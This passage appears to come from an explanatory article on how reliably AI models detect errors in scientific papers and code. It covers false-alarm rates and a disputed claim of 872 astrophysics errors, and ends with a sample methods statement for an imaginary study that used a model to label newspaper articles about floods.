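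The 99% detection rate applies to papers with a single error. Models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper had several, and their stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding when a person could skip the review. A high detection rate doesn't rule out false alarms, since a checker that flagged every sentence would find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms with an older model than the one that reached 99%.

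Results on other material have been much lower. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested 2025 models on 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction, and none scored much above 21%. Those models were weaker, but the errors may also have been harder to find, because they had already got past the authors and reviewers. In the more recent tests by Zhaohe Dong, an AI auditor that read general-purpose programs eight times found 30% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct ones.

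The share of such an auditor's warnings that are right depends on how common faults are. If 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty, it flags 30 of them along with 144 correct ones, so only 17% of its warnings are right. If half the programs are faulty, 65% are right. On scientific code, the auditor wrongly flagged 68.7% of correct programs at first, and 36% after Dong narrowed the task to one step.

False alarms do damage when someone publishes them unchecked. In November 2026, a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. The post mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of these got only shallow screening for things like plagiarism and retractions. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

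Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the claims. In the first on the list, the AI objected to a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations of galaxies. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. The AI had relied on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid using alone. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 claims are the AI's errors and that experts are now spending their time correcting them. Torrey chose papers he already knew, so his checks don't give an error rate for the whole list, but 872 clearly can't be taken as a count of mistakes in the papers.

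Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician, had a much better experience using AI to check a few dozen papers for *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, including one that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, and all five mistakes were real. With so small a sample, almost half of such flags could still be wrong in the long run. A flaw in a proof is also easier to confirm than an overstated match between a simulation and astronomical observations, and Castillo-Ramirez checked every flag before making it public.

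*RECLAIM* reports that the organisers of the ICML reproduction project also rechecked every claimed falsification. Conversely, *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that a claim isn't certified just because a checker failed to break it, and that a second model may share the first one's blind spots.

Ordinary code is the better choice for any check it can do. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that found 80% of numerical errors by running calculations on each claim. A leading model matched that rate just by reading, but outsiders can inspect only the calculations. Like the papers it checks, an AI reading also depends on a model that may soon be gone. Code can't catch everything, though. Zhaohe Dong's AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25 fabricated reports that the tracing program had missed.

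Authors are best placed to run these checks, because they can dismiss a false alarm in minutes and nobody's reputation suffers. Tim Gehrunger reports in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many mathematicians already do so before posting a paper. In a comparison of posted papers, counterexamples showed that a central claim needed reworking in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026, compared with 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September.

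The second figure is just two papers, and authors may have improved for other reasons. If authors and auditors use similar models, the audit will miss whatever the authors' checks missed, so the true improvement could be smaller than it appears.

### A methods statement with every item filled in

The statement below combines the items from Dong and colleagues with those from Iacono, and adds entries for human labels and automated checks. It describes an imaginary study of how often regional newspapers mention climate change when they report on floods. Only the model identifiers, software versions and retirement date are real.

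| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | About 37% of 3,000 articles on floods, published from 2015 to 2025, mention climate change. |
| Model and version | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 |
| Role | Labels each article "yes" or "no". The claim is about newspapers, not the model. |
| Dates of use | 7 to 9 September 2026 |
| Access | OpenAI's API, Chat Completions, United States. Each request was separate, with no memory, search or tools. |
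| Prompt | "Does this article mention climate change? Answer yes or no." The article followed. We added no system prompt or examples. |
| Settings | Temperature 0, top-p 1, at most 5 output tokens, no seed. This model has no reasoning-effort setting. |
| Scaffold | None. One script sent the articles and saved the answers. |
| Runs | Three per article. All three agreed on 2,910 articles (97%), and we used the majority answer for the rest. |
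| Failed requests | Four articles got no usable answer. Two people labelled them. |
| Use and cost | 9,000 requests, 8.1 million input tokens and 45,000 output tokens, about $21 |
| Human check | Two people labelled 400 random articles. The model recognised 92% of the articles that mention climate change and wrongly labelled 6% of the others "yes". |
| Correction | The model labelled 38% of articles "yes". Correcting for its errors gives $(38 - 6)/(92 - 6) \approx 37\%$, with a margin of about 3 points either way from the human sample. |
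| Open-weight comparison | google/gemma-4-31B-it, revision 518276fb130d, in bf16 precision, not fine-tuned. It labelled 36% of articles "yes", which also gives 37% after correction. |
| Environment for the comparison | vLLM 0.23.0, Transformers 5.12.1, one NVIDIA H200 chip, two hours. We keep a copy of the weights. |
| Retirement status | OpenAI had announced no date when we ran the study. On 1 December 2026 it listed 14 January 2027. |
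| Plan for after retirement | The archive holds all 9,000 raw responses with dates, the Gemma outputs, the human labels and the code. After 14 January, nobody will be able to repeat the GPT-4o runs through OpenAI's API. |
| Material we can't share | The article texts, which are under copyright. The archive lists each article's newspaper, date and headline. |
| Automated checks | A script recalculates every number in the paper from the archive. An AI agent reported seven possible problems, and we fixed four and rejected three. Its report and our replies are in the archive. |
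| Changes since the runs | OpenAI has scheduled the model's retirement, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. Neither changes the saved labels. |
| Rerun on a newer model | None, because the claim doesn't depend on what the newest models can do. |
| Next review | When we add the articles from 2026, or on 1 December 2027, whichever comes first |
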